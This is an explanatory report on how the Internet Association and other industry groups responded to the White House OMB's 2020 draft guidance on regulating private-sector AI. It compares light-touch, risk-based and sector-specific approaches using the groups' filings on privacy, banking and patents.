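# The Internet Association's Comments on the White House's 2020 Guidance for Regulating AI

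## The draft memorandum and the Internet Association

On January 7, 2020, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' budgets and regulations, released a draft memorandum on how agencies should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the private sector and invited public comment. The Internet Association was a Washington lobbying group for large internet companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. Several of its members were among the country's biggest developers of AI, so OMB's instructions to regulators could affect them directly.

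OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews other agencies' significant draft rules before they take effect. OMB does not regulate companies itself, but this review gives it influence over regulation. An agency that ignored OMB's advice on AI would still have to submit its significant draft rules to that office.

### From executive order to request for comments

The memorandum began with an executive order, a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Trump, 2019), or Executive Order 13859, dealt mostly with research funding, access to federal data, technical standards and training. Its section on regulation gave OMB 180 days from February 11, 2019 to send all agency heads a memorandum guiding their approaches to AI and covering possible ways to reduce barriers to its use. OMB first had to publish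 a draft for public comment. After the final memorandum was issued, agencies with regulatory powers would have 180 days to submit plans for following it. OMB missed its August 2019 deadline and published the draft five months later.

US agencies usually consult the public through a request for comments. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone, including companies and trade groups, may submit comments before the deadline. The agency can reject them. The Administrative Procedure Act requires this step for most binding regulations. The AI memorandum was guidance to agencies and placed no duties on companies, so the obligation to consult came from Trump's order instead.

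OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register on January 13, with comments due by March 13. Commenters filed through regulations.gov, where OMB promised to post everything it received without redaction. *AI Update* (2020), from the law firm Covington & Burling, gave the docket number as OMB_FRDOC_0001-0261.

### What the draft asked of agencies

Russell Vought, OMB's acting director, started from the view that many uses of AI raise no new issues. Agencies should consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary, and holding back may be the right choice. Vought's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) then set out ten principles for agencies to take into account:

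1. Public trust: promote reliable and trustworthy applications, because adoption depends on trust.
2. Public participation: give people ample chance to contribute at every stage of rulemaking.
3. Scientific integrity and information quality: hold influential information to a high standard, and check that training data are good enough for the intended use.
4. Risk assessment and management: decide which risks are acceptable, without trying to remove every foreseeable one.
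5. Benefits and costs: weigh the full effects on society, including who gains and who loses.
6. Flexibility: regulate performance, and avoid prescribing technical specifications.
7. Fairness and non-discrimination: ask whether an application increases or reduces discrimination compared with existing processes.
8. Disclosure and transparency: consider telling people when AI is in use, but first check whether existing law is enough.
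9. Safety and security: attend to weaknesses and malicious use throughout design and operation.
10. Interagency coordination: share experience and keep policies consistent.

Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has directed agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits. Vought's draft was more specific about the baseline. It said agencies should compare an AI system with whatever it complements or replaces, and with the risk that people already tolerate in existing systems. For example, if a program misses four tumors in every hundred X-rays and the radiologists who would otherwise read them miss six, the program is an improvement, and an agency would need some other reason to restrict it. Vought also wanted agencies to ask whether AI changes the type of error, so it would still matter if the program's four misses were tumors that any radiologist would have caught. Where there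 is no existing system to compare, the draft said agencies should evaluate the cost of not using the AI.

A technical appendix explained how to conduct a cost-benefit analysis. An agency first states the problem, such as a market failure or a threat to privacy or civil liberties. It then estimates the benefits and costs of each option, where possible in physical units (such as accidents avoided) as well as in dollars, and describes what it cannot quantify.

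In its best-known phrase, the draft says agencies must avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to "such an impossibly ...". Vought used "must" when telling agencies to avoid excessive precaution and needlessly hampering innovation, but "should" when telling them what to consider or promote on fairness, disclosure and security. However, the appendix warns that an AI system's pursuit of its defined goals may diverge from what people intended, and that companies could deploy AI in ways that favor incumbents over new competitors.

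Vought also raised preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. He wrote that agencies could sometimes use their authority against inconsistent, burdensome or duplicative state laws that hinder a national market. He advised them to consider not acting where a uniform national standard is not essential. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), a law firm with technology clients, compared this to the debate at the time over whether a national privacy law should override state privacy laws.

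If an agency concluded that existing rules were sufficient, or that a new one would cost more than it was worth, it could do nothing or choose a non-regulatory option. Vought gave three examples:

- Sector-specific guidance or frameworks. An agency uses its existing authority to issue policy statements or testing frameworks for its own field, possibly written together with industry.
- Pilot programs and experiments. An agency grants waivers or exemptions from its rules, or offers a safe harbor (protection from penalties for those who stay within set conditions), and collects data that might inform a later rule.
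- Voluntary consensus standards. Industry and other parties agree on technical standards that nobody is legally bound to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Agencies should prefer these, and should consider relying on private-sector programs that check conformity before proposing regulations or compliance schemes of their own.

Davis Wright Tremaine saw these options as useful to companies as well as agencies, because a company facing a proposed rule could point to one of them as an alternative.

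Finally, each agency with regulatory powers over AI had to send OMB a plan within 180 days of the final memorandum. The template had five headings: the statutes that authorize the agency to regulate AI, the AI-related information it already collects from companies, the important uses of AI in its field, the existing rules that hold AI back, and any AI regulations it was planning. Agencies were to consult stakeholders on the uses and the barriers, which gave industry a second chance to offer its views after the comment period. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *White House Proposes Binding AI Principles for Regulators* (2020) that the last heading in effect made agencies reveal and re-evaluate anything they were preparing that might affect private AI. The exercise seems to have produced little. According to the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities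 To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), only the health department appears to have responded in detail.

### What the draft left out

Vought confined the draft to AI developed and used outside the federal government. This excluded agencies' own software and, as Multichannel News' *CES 2020* (2020) pointed out, facial recognition by law enforcement. The draft also covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialized tasks, and not "general" AI that might match or exceed people across many fields. Vought took no position on any particular technology. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the draft contained no policy on deepfakes or algorithmic decision-making and no outright ban on new rules.

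The draft did not bind independent agencies either, such as the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, which have traditionally operated outside direct presidential control. A White House official told Multichannel News that OMB expected them to follow the guidance voluntarily, as they had followed similar instructions before. The Department of Transportation would have to apply the principles to drones, and the Food and Drug Administration to medical devices. The lack of binding force over independent agencies left a large gap for internet companies, because the Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including theirs. Vought addressed the final version, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (November 2020), to independent agencies as well.

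### Light-touch, risk-based and sector-specific regulation

Three terms run through the debate about the draft, and people often use them as if they came as a set.

Under light-touch regulation, agencies add binding rules only where existing law and voluntary measures fall short. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, named this as one of the draft's goals. Under risk-based regulation, the strictness of the rules depends on how likely and how serious the harm from a use is. Vought's appendix describes a tiered version. For low-risk uses, an agency might require only disclosure or consumer education, or not regulate at all. For high-risk uses, it should consider the effect on individuals, the backup systems, and how anyone would detect and repair a failure. Sector-specific regulation leaves AI in each field, such as medicine or lending, to the agency already responsible for that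 field, with no single law or regulator for all AI. Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, was referring to this approach when she told reporters that the White House wanted to avoid "top-down, one-size-fits-all, blanket regulations".

An approach to AI regulation can be risk-based, sector-specific or light-touch without being the other two. A legislature could pass a single AI law for every industry, with heavy licensing duties for dangerous uses and none for trivial ones. That would be risk-based, but neither light-touch nor sector-specific. A medical regulator could require clinical trials for every AI tool in a hospital, including the appointment scheduler, which would be only sector-specific. A national AI office that published only voluntary advice, the same for everyone, would be light-touch, but neither risk-based nor sector-specific.

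The draft combines all three, though they conflict somewhat. Vought wanted each agency to fit its approach to its own field, but he also wanted consistent risk assessment "across various agencies and various technologies". Praising the draft as risk-based therefore revealed little about a commenter's position. Someone who wants strict rules for hiring software and someone who wants almost no rules can both use the term sincerely while disagreeing about which uses are high-risk and what to do about them.

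### The Internet Association

The Internet Association named 14 member companies at its launch in September 2012, including Amazon, eBay, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Yahoo. The group grew out of a fight over two anti-piracy bills in Congress, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the Protect IP Act. The companies feared that the bills would block or punish their sites for containing pirated material. Online protests stopped the bills, but the episode had frightened the industry. Fortune's *New Internet lobbying group takes on big media* (2012) described the group as Silicon Valley's answer to the political power of the media companies. GBH's *Google, Amazon, eBay, Facebook Among Those Forming New Lobbying Group* (2012), citing the Washington Post, reported that the group also aimed more broadly to resist new rules for the industry.

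By early 2020 the Internet Association had more than 40 members and six offices, and lobbied at the federal, state, local and international levels. An executive from Rackspace, a cloud-computing company, chaired its board, and a Microsoft executive was vice chair. Google, Amazon and Facebook were still members. The membership had long extended well beyond search and social media. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael M. Beckerman Biography* (2015) lists 35 member companies, including Airbnb, the tax-software maker Intuit, the health-records company Practice Fusion and three ride-hailing firms. These companies answered to quite different regulators. The association's leadership also changed during the comment period. Michael Beckerman, who had run the group since its founding, left on February 29, and its general counsel, Jon Berroya, became interim head on March 1, twelve days before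 comments were due.

Much of the Internet Association's work was defensive. It promoted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the law that shields internet companies from most liability for what their users post. Koenig's *Platforms, Cybersecurity Groups Blast Online Filters Ruling* (2020) reported that in June 2020 the group urged the Supreme Court to review a decision that it thought would expose online filtering to lawsuits. The group also published economic research, such as the quarterly figures on hiring and internet use in *IA Industry Indicators* (2020). It supported some regulation too. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet service providers from blocking or slowing content, the group joined the legal action to restore them, as Fortune (2018) reported. The rules restricted the providers and protected the Association's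 members, who feared having to pay for faster connections.

The Association closed at the end of 2021. Axios' *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* (2021) reported that its board had voted on December 15 to dissolve it, about a month after news broke that Microsoft and Uber were leaving. The board's statement cited the industry's "tremendous growth and change". An unnamed source told Axios that Microsoft's exit had caused a financial crisis and that the group had been paralyzed on big policy questions. Bloomberg's *Tech Loses Once Powerful Lobbying Group Amid Industry Divisions* (2021) also reported money trouble and competing interests. Spotify, a member, supported antitrust legislation aimed at Amazon, Google and Facebook's parent company, which were also members. A group with such divided members can argue only for positions they all accept, and the Association stayed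 silent on antitrust. Other industry lobbying groups continued to operate, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and NetChoice.

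## The Internet Association's position on AI regulation

No copy of the Internet Association's comments to OMB or reliable report of their contents has been found, so its other filings and statements are the best evidence of its position. Three days after the deadline, Herchenroeder (2020), in *Industry Groups Back OMB AI Guidance; CDT Wants Concrete Actions*, reported that industry groups supported the draft. The Association may well have been among them, but general support would not show which parts it wanted OMB to change.

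Its members' views are not a reliable guide to the Association's position. Google filed its own comments with OMB, and the big companies had also commented on AI without the Association in 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how the government should take part in setting AI standards. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* lists replies from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but none from the Association.

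### What the Association told other bodies

The Association's fullest statement on regulation is about privacy. In September 2018, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked how the administration should approach consumer privacy. The Internet Association replied that Congress should pass a comprehensive federal law. It wanted the law to be risk-based, with companies' duties depending on the sensitivity of the data, the context and the risk of "tangible harm". It also wanted performance standards, which set a result and let companies choose how to reach it. For example, if the law required companies to make their use of data easy to understand, a company could comply with a settings page or a notice when it collects the data. The Association wanted the law to preempt state privacy laws and not to mandate any particular technology.

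Much of this resembles OMB's draft, so the Association probably did not object to the draft's preference for flexible, risk-based rules. But it was asking for a new law on privacy because California had passed a broad privacy law that June, and it complained of a "patchwork" of conflicting state requirements. States had done much less on AI, so it is hard to infer from this whether the Association wanted any new federal AI rules.

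Sean Perryman, the Association's director of diversity and inclusion policy, made two statements in 2019. In a letter to a House subcommittee, he conceded that AI can perpetuate historical bias in data (Internet Association, 2019). He listed remedies that companies were already using, such as human review, more diverse data and audits of the output. He wrote that many members used "some or all" of them, a description that would include a company using only one. He did not ask Congress to require any of them. The letter shows that the Association accepted the problem and preferred a voluntary response, but it did not address OMB's questions about when an agency should step in.

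Perryman's other statement, the Internet Association's *Statement On The Reintroduction Of The AI In Government Act*, has even less bearing on the draft. It thanked two senators for a bill on the federal government's use of AI and praised public-private collaboration. OMB's draft excluded government use, so the Association's support for the bill doesn't show what it thought about regulating companies.

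The Association also joined two other technology groups in advising the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. Their undated *Comments of Internet Association, High Tech Inventors Alliance, TechNet* seem to come from around the time of OMB's consultation, because they mention that the US patent office had recently asked for views on AI and had not yet reported. The groups argued that existing patent law could handle AI and that global changes would be premature. They said that an inventor who cannot explain how her trained model reaches its results can still describe its structure, its functions and the data needed to build it, and they compared such models to drugs that work in ways their inventors do not fully understand.

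In a joint filing, the Internet Association, the High Tech Inventors Alliance and TechNet called for regular technical training for patent examiners, because examiners unfamiliar with AI might approve overly broad patents. They considered training a better response than new policy. On copyright, they opposed protection for works created solely by AI and opposed making developers buy licenses for the material their systems learn from. The filing fits a general preference for using existing law and improving the responsible agency's expertise. However, patent and copyright law mostly determines ownership, so a group could reject new patent rules and still accept new safety rules. The joint filing may also leave out points on which the three groups differed.

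The closest match to OMB's subject is a July 2021 letter from the Internet Association (2021), written more than fifteen months after OMB's deadline. It responded to five federal financial regulators that had asked about banks' use of AI. The Association advised them to build on existing rules, consider how regulation would affect uses with little or no risk, and add specific guidance where a use raised a unique problem. It also proposed that requirements for explainability (how well people can understand how a system turns inputs into outputs) should depend on the impact of the use. This is a risk-based approach within one sector. The Association may have given OMB the same advice in 2020, but a letter about banking is not evidence that it did.

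### The arguments, premise by premise

The Association did not set out its reasoning step by step, and the strongest version of each argument needs premises missing from these filings. The Association made the points labeled "stated", while those labeled "reconstructed" are ones the argument needs but the Association did not supply.

The argument for light-touch regulation runs as follows:

1. AI can do a great deal of good, and badly designed rules would delay it. (Stated.) Perryman's letter predicted benefits in healthcare, transportation and education, and warned against "stifling innovation".
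2. Existing law already covers many of the possible harms. (Stated in part.) The Internet Association told NTIA that more than 15 federal statutes, besides general consumer-protection and competition law, applied to privacy and related matters. It made no such count for AI.
3. Companies have their own reasons to fix many of the remaining problems. (Stated.) The Internet Association told the financial regulators that the industry had strong incentives to improve explainability.
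4. Prescriptive rules become obsolete as technology changes. (Stated, about privacy.)
5. Withdrawing a bad rule is harder than adding a missing one. (Reconstructed.)
6. The harm done while an agency waits is usually smaller than the loss from regulating too early, or someone can repair it afterwards. (Reconstructed.)

Therefore, new binding rules should be a last resort. This argument depends mostly on the sixth premise. Without it, the drawbacks of rules would not justify waiting, because waiting has drawbacks too.

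The argument for risk-based regulation needs fewer steps:

1. The same technique can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. (Stated in substance.) The 2021 letter distinguished automating rote tasks from deciding who gets credit.
2. Safeguards have costs. (Stated.) The Internet Association wrote that the models that perform best on large, complex datasets can be the hardest to explain, so requiring a full explanation may mean accepting worse performance.
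3. A safeguard is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. (Reconstructed.)
4. Regulators can sort uses by risk reasonably well before the harm occurs. (Reconstructed.)

The Association argued that rules should be stricter where the likely harm is greater. To help financial regulators apply this principle, it named five factors: the severity of the use case, the importance of the goods or services at stake, the impact on the person affected, the decision-maker's other controls, and the complexity of the model. The first four bear on how much harm an unexplained decision could do, which makes complexity an odd addition. The Association seems to have meant that regulators should ask for less explanation of models that are harder to explain, which could excuse an opaque model even where the stakes are high.

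For sector-specific regulation, the case is:

1. What counts as a mistake, and how much it matters, varies by field. (Stated in part.) After a Senate hearing on algorithms, the Internet Association's *IA Statement on Communications, Media and Broadband Subcommittee Hearing* rejected "one-size-fits-all policies", but it was referring to different uses within the internet industry.
2. The agency that already oversees a field understands it better than a new AI regulator would. (Reconstructed.)
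3. Rules from a general AI regulator would overlap with existing ones and sometimes conflict with them. (Reconstructed.) The Association complained about overlapping privacy laws, but did not extend the point to an AI regulator.
4. Existing agencies, taken together, cover the uses that matter. (Reconstructed.)

The Internet Association argued that each agency should oversee AI in its own field. This fits poorly with its privacy comments, which accepted separate federal laws for health, financial and children's data but called for "a single set of regulations regardless of the industry sector" for practices not already regulated at the federal level. The Association evidently thought that sector-by-sector privacy law had left a gap. Search engines, social networks and online marketplaces have no dedicated regulator for AI either, so a purely sector-specific approach would leave much of the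 business of the Association's members to general consumer law.

### One method, two uses

A streaming service and a bank could buy the same machine-learning software, which compares its predictions about past cases with what happened and adjusts itself to reduce its errors. The streaming service trains it on viewing histories to predict whether a subscriber will finish a film, then recommends the ten films with the highest scores. The bank trains it on old loans to predict whether an applicant will repay, and refuses anyone whose score is too low. A bad recommendation wastes a subscriber's evening, while a wrongly refused loan may keep a family from buying a house.

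The Video Privacy Protection Act already limits what the streaming service may disclose about people's viewing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids the bank from discriminating on grounds such as race or sex, and entitles rejected applicants to the reasons. The Association included both laws in its list for NTIA. They apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. The three approaches differ in what they would add to these laws.

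| Approach | Recommending films | Scoring loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Light-touch | No new rule. | No new rule unless existing law proves inadequate, for example because lenders using AI cannot give accurate reasons for refusals. |
| Risk-based | Nothing, or a notice that software chose the list. | Tests for accuracy and bias, an explanation for each refusal, and perhaps a human review. |
| Sector-specific | No regulator specializes in film recommendations, so the Federal Trade Commission's general powers are the main check. | The financial regulators decide, and could be strict or lenient. |

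Light-touch and risk-based regulators would treat the films almost identically. They would treat the loans differently if nobody yet knew whether the software was fair. A risk-based regulator could require tests before the bank used it, because the stakes are high, while a light-touch regulator would first want evidence that lending law was failing.

The Internet Association agreed that explanations matter when a model decides who is eligible for credit. But it thought a bank might reasonably use a model it could not fully explain to detect fraud, as long as testing showed that the model was accurate and reliable. That is plausible if the program only flags payments for an employee to check. If it can freeze an account by itself, a false alarm may leave a customer unable to pay the rent. The Association had told the regulators that a lack of explainability is generally a problem when a decision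 denies someone important goods or services. By that test, some fraud detection belongs in the same category as credit decisions.

Recommendations do not always belong in the lowest risk tier either. In October 2021, members of Congress introduced a bill to make platforms liable for some recommendations that contribute to serious injury. The Internet Association's *Statement On Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act* opposed it, noting that algorithms also recommend shows and build playlists. This is a fair warning about broad legal definitions, but it does not establish that ranking posts for a depressed teenager is as harmless as ranking films. A risk-based regulator could treat the two differently even if the software were identical.

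### What the members stood to gain

The Association's positions on AI would have helped its members. Lighter rules would reduce the cost of launching and changing products. The Association told financial regulators that its members sold cloud and AI services to banks, so fewer restrictions on banks could mean more sales. A right to train AI on copyrighted material without licenses would save developers money. The court decisions that the three groups cited in support of this right included Google's victory in a case over its scanning of library books.

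These interests sometimes favored more government. Stricter patent examination would protect large technology companies from lawsuits over vague patents, and a national privacy law would spare them from following many different state laws. The Association wanted the Federal Trade Commission to enforce that law, but called it "premature" to conclude that the commission needed new powers to write rules and impose civil penalties.

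The Internet Association warned NTIA that strict limits on collecting data could make AI discriminatory. This argument suits companies that want more data, but it is also true that a system trained on too few examples from some group may serve that group badly. The Association's example is weaker. Street Bump, a Boston app, used sensors in people's phones to detect potholes, and ended up directing repairs to wealthier neighborhoods, where more people carried smartphones. Collecting more data from the same phones would not have fixed this. The city needed information about streets where few people had the app, so the example supports collecting more representative data, which may or may not mean collecting more data overall.

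Companies also know things about their systems that regulators need to learn. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US regulations and extracted the evidence that commenters cited. They concluded that their findings complicate the idea that industry can capture regulators through comments alone, by controlling the information regulators receive. The findings do not establish that any particular commenter is reliable, but agencies can check the evidence a commenter cites.

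The Association supported some filings with more evidence than others. Its comments to WIPO cite court decisions, foreign legislation and WIPO's patent statistics. Its 2021 letter on banking refers to members' "years of experience", but the footnotes contain only a description of the Association and references to the regulators' request. The letter's central factual claim is that the most accurate models are sometimes the hardest to explain. It includes no test results to support this, although members that sold such models to banks were well placed to provide them.

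## How other industry commenters compared

Google (2020) sent OMB its own comments on March 12, a day before the deadline, and the larger business groups filed at about the same time. They praised the draft memorandum, so they differed mostly in what they asked OMB to change.

The commenters were involved with AI in different ways. Google develops AI and sells it to other businesses. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet represent technology companies. Google, Amazon and Facebook belonged to both CCIA and the Internet Association. Business Roundtable represents the chief executives of the largest US employers, whose companies both develop and use AI. The American Bankers Association represents banks, which regulators already inspect. Zest AI (2020), which builds AI models for consumer credit decisions, also filed comments.

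### New rules or existing law

CCIA (2020) said that regulators should first ask whether a technology raises issues that existing regulations do not cover. If a new rule was needed, CCIA wanted it to be technology-neutral, governing outcomes whether or not anyone used AI. For example, a technology-neutral rule would prohibit unfair loan refusals rather than tell lenders which type of model to use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, made the same request in *200313 Comments AI Regulatory Guidance OMB* (2020).

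Business Roundtable argued that an agency should regulate only if there is a market failure or another compelling need for the government to step in, and nothing less intrusive than regulation could meet that need. It took this test from Executive Order 12866. Vought had already told agencies to establish that regulation was necessary before considering it, so Business Roundtable was mainly asking OMB to make the decision whether to regulate central to the memorandum and explain how the rest of the document bore on it.

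The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted agencies to look for rules to remove. It asked OMB to require this in line with Executive Order 13771, Trump's 2017 order telling agencies to identify two regulations to repeal for each new one. Vought's appendix mentioned that order only in its advice on reviewing old rules.

Google was more open to new regulation. It thought existing frameworks were a good starting point for uses such as AI-powered medical devices, but that governments might have to update their rules "or even create new regulatory frameworks" for other uses. It did not say which ones, so the concession committed it to very little.

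Business Roundtable did give an example, saying that driverless cars might need a clear set of rules. A company that spends years designing such a car might well prefer a clear rule to none. Business Roundtable also complained that the draft discussed sector-specific approaches only as an alternative to regulation. This was a little unfair, because Vought also told agencies to allow for such approaches when coordinating their AI policies, but he discussed them in detail only in the section on non-regulatory options.

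The American Bankers Association considered new banking rules for AI unnecessary. It compared AI to the early internet, where regulation had come to focus on what people did online rather than on the internet itself. Banks were already using AI widely to detect fraud but had been slow to use it in lending. The group blamed this on uncertainty about the rules, so it asked regulators to clarify them.

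Commenters meant different things when they argued that existing law was enough. Existing law subjects banks to regular examinations and to guidance that their models should be challenged by people who did not build them, while search engines have no equivalent examiner. The Internet Association's 2021 letter on banking came close to the bankers' position.

### Discrimination

The sharpest disagreement about existing law concerned disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others. For example, a mortgage model might give lower scores to people with short credit histories, even though it doesn't use race. If Black applicants have shorter histories on average, the lender may have unintentionally violated the Fair Housing Act, unless considering credit history length is necessary for a legitimate business purpose that no less discriminatory method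 could achieve.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cautioned against any agency action that "extends a disparate impact standard". The American Bankers Association accepted that the standard applied to housing loans and asked how to comply with it. It wanted regulators to agree on how banks should test their models under both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which does not expressly mention disparate impact. Small banks often lack the expertise to run these tests, and a vendor may refuse to check whether its model still works without a suspect factor. The association also wanted a lighter burden, and it supported the housing department's efforts to change its rules, including a proposal for new defenses for lenders that use algorithms.

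Business Roundtable wrote that AI should not intentionally discriminate on prohibited grounds in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. Yet it listed only unintentional causes of unfair outcomes: designers' unconscious bias, bad data and errors in the algorithm. It proposed testing and mitigation throughout a system's life, and more federal research, to address them. Vought had gone further in one respect by asking agencies to consider "unintended discrimination" too.

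Google pointed out that improving one measure of fairness can worsen another. For example, if a bank approves the same share of applicants from two groups, the approved borrowers in one group may default more often. Google asked OMB to have agencies promote good practice as well as assess systems for fairness. The Chamber said that removing all bias might be technically impossible, and recommended safeguards and monitoring after deployment. In its announcement, TechNet called mitigating bias critically important.

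### Which uses are high-risk

Vought told agencies to match their approach to the degree of risk, but left each agency to decide which uses in its field were high-risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that agencies would reach very different conclusions, and asked OMB to issue narrow guidelines later. It suggested considering human life and safety, critical infrastructure, the stability of financial markets, and whether a system could cause "concrete harm to individuals". The Internet Association had used a similar limit, "tangible harm", in its privacy comments. Both phrases clearly cover an injury or a denied loan, but it is less clear whether they cover surveillance.

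The Chamber also wanted agencies to distinguish a system's developer from its operator. This matters to companies that sell general-purpose software, because a customer may use it in a dangerous way that the seller never planned.

Business Roundtable thought more scrutiny and explanation might be appropriate for high-risk AI, "particularly military, law enforcement or national security purposes", but said agencies should not routinely apply standards for high-risk AI to other systems. The draft memorandum excluded the federal government's own use of AI, so it did not cover much of what Business Roundtable was willing to see regulated more strictly.

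Google named no high-risk categories. Like the draft, it wanted agencies to count the risk of not using a system, and it gave the example of drones that inspect wind turbines so that workers don't have to climb hundreds of feet. This approach is sound as long as the agency also counts all the risks of using the system, such as the loss of privacy for neighbors when a drone with a camera flies over them.

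Google also wanted agencies to run pilot programs before regulating, so they would not have to rely only on forecasts of harm. A six-month trial would catch common errors but could easily miss a failure that happens once in ten years.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, proposed the highest threshold for regulation. Its *Comments regarding “Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications”* (2020) argued that rules for otherwise beneficial technology should focus on harms that are highly probable, irreversible and catastrophic. But the same comment also accepted narrow regulations for "real and specific harms", which is a very different test. A hiring program that wrongly rejects older applicants, for example, does specific harm that isn't catastrophic.

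The American College of Radiology, which represents doctors who might use AI at work, made a more practical request. Rowe reported in *Radiologists propose AI priorities to federal regulators* that the group recommended working with outside organizations to define uses for AI and monitor its performance in practice.

### Disclosure and explanation

Vought had written that the right amount of disclosure depends on context, and no commenter asked for a general duty to explain AI decisions. Google added that transparency can conflict with privacy, and asked that any disclosure measures not be "overly broad". Business Roundtable wanted to protect proprietary information and to keep bad actors from learning how to get around a system. For example, a bank that publishes exactly what triggers its fraud alarm would help thieves avoid it. Business Roundtable also observed that "explainable" had no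 agreed definition yet, and wanted the government to fund research on it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce divided transparency into understandability and interpretability. Understandability lets an ordinary person see roughly how a system works and which factors affect a decision. Interpretability lets an expert, such as an auditor or an agency official, understand why the system made a particular decision. The Chamber conceded that interpretability is difficult for the most advanced systems and suggested that examining their inputs, training and outputs might work better.

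However, the Chamber said that agencies should not require companies to hand over source code, algorithms or data sets, or to give access to them. Without the data, an official could test a system's outputs but would have to rely on the company's description of the system's inputs and training. The limit on access therefore weakened the alternative the Chamber had just proposed. An agency could inspect the data confidentially, but that would still be the kind of mandatory access the Chamber opposed.

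The American Bankers Association had a different concern, that examiners would demand more explanation of a model just because it was labeled "machine learning". Banks have used statistical models for decades, and regulators' guidance on models already covers machine learning. The group argued that the demands should depend on whether a model carried more risk than a comparable traditional one. It also noted that the existing guidance allowed banks to use opaque tools for some purposes with suitable controls.

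The Internet Association's 2021 letter likewise tied explanation to the impact of each use.

### Voluntary standards and "soft law"

The American Action Forum made the fullest case for the draft's non-regulatory options (guidance, pilot programs and voluntary standards), which it called "soft law". Technology often changes faster than agencies can write formal rules, a difficulty known as the pacing problem, but agencies can revise guidance quickly. Guidance also gives companies some certainty. The Forum cited driverless cars as a field where this approach had worked.

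The Forum admitted that soft law could let agencies expand their power without accountability. A company may feel obliged to follow "voluntary" advice from the agency that licenses its products, even though the agency never had to put that advice through formal rulemaking. The Forum paid less attention to the risk that companies will ignore the advice. It preferred remedies after harm has occurred, which work only if the victims find out. For example, a job applicant whom a program ranked last may never know that the program existed.

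Voluntary standards can also become part of regulations, so whoever writes them may end up writing some of the rules. Vought reminded agencies that a 1995 law requires them to use voluntary consensus standards in their regulations instead of government-specific ones, unless this would be unlawful or impractical.

This gave companies a strong reason to want standards bodies involved early. Business Roundtable asked agencies to take their concerns to these bodies first, and suggested work on detecting bias, tracing a system's outputs and using simulated data. Google proposed that standards bodies help agencies design flexible approaches. The Chamber wanted more resources for NIST.

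Vought's draft said that targeted agency schemes for checking whether products meet standards were "essential" to flexible regulation. Google, the Chamber and Business Roundtable all praised voluntary standards, but none of them addressed this part of the draft.

Pilot programs were popular too, but the American Bankers Association said that banks "are only as innovative as their least innovative regulator". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could waive some of its rules for a new product, but other regulators did not always have to honor the waiver. A bank with several regulators could therefore join one agency's pilot and still get into trouble with another.

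### Consistency among agencies, states and countries

Everyone disliked conflicting rules, but they worried about different conflicts.

| Commenter | Federal agencies | US states | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Share experience and avoid piecemeal action | No request | Align rules with countries that share democratic values |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Build a shared platform for collaboration | Preempt state AI rules, with one exception | Use trade rules to remove barriers to US exports |
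| Business Roundtable | Keep AI rules generally uniform | Preemption may be appropriate | Make European standards interoperable with US approaches |
| American Bankers Association | Give banks consistent guidance | No request | No request |
| American Action Forum | Cooperate, but vary rules by industry | Allow experiments whose effects stay within a state | Avoid Europe's precautionary approach |

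The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued most strongly for overriding state laws. It said that preemption might be inappropriate only in some industries where states already had robust regulation. Insurance would probably be one of them. Vought had advised agencies to consider holding back where a uniform national standard was not "essential", and the Chamber asked OMB to define "essential". A loose definition would have encouraged agencies to override more state laws, though OMB could not give them legal powers that they lacked. On discrimination, however, the Chamber said that new approaches should not replace established definitions, "including state laws".

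Business Roundtable valued states as places to test policies, but thought AI offered fewer such opportunities because data and devices constantly cross state borders. It called for a federal privacy law, as the Internet Association had done in 2018. Google did not ask OMB to do anything about state law.

The European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI in February 2020, while OMB's comment period was open. Business Roundtable feared a repeat of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that also binds many American companies. Vought had told agencies to make sure that US regulation did not put American companies at a disadvantage, and Business Roundtable wanted them to work against disadvantages from foreign regulation too.

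### How far the guidance should reach

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to follow the memorandum. It asked the administration to promote the memorandum to them and said they should adopt its approach themselves.

The Chamber wanted the guidance to do less on competition. It objected to Vought's warning that companies could deploy AI in ways that favor incumbents, saying agencies should not assume AI would "necessarily" harm competition, though Vought had said only that it could. The Chamber also thought the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission should handle competition, rather than every agency that regulates AI. Business Roundtable, by contrast, wanted agencies to check whether their own sector-specific rules would hurt competition.

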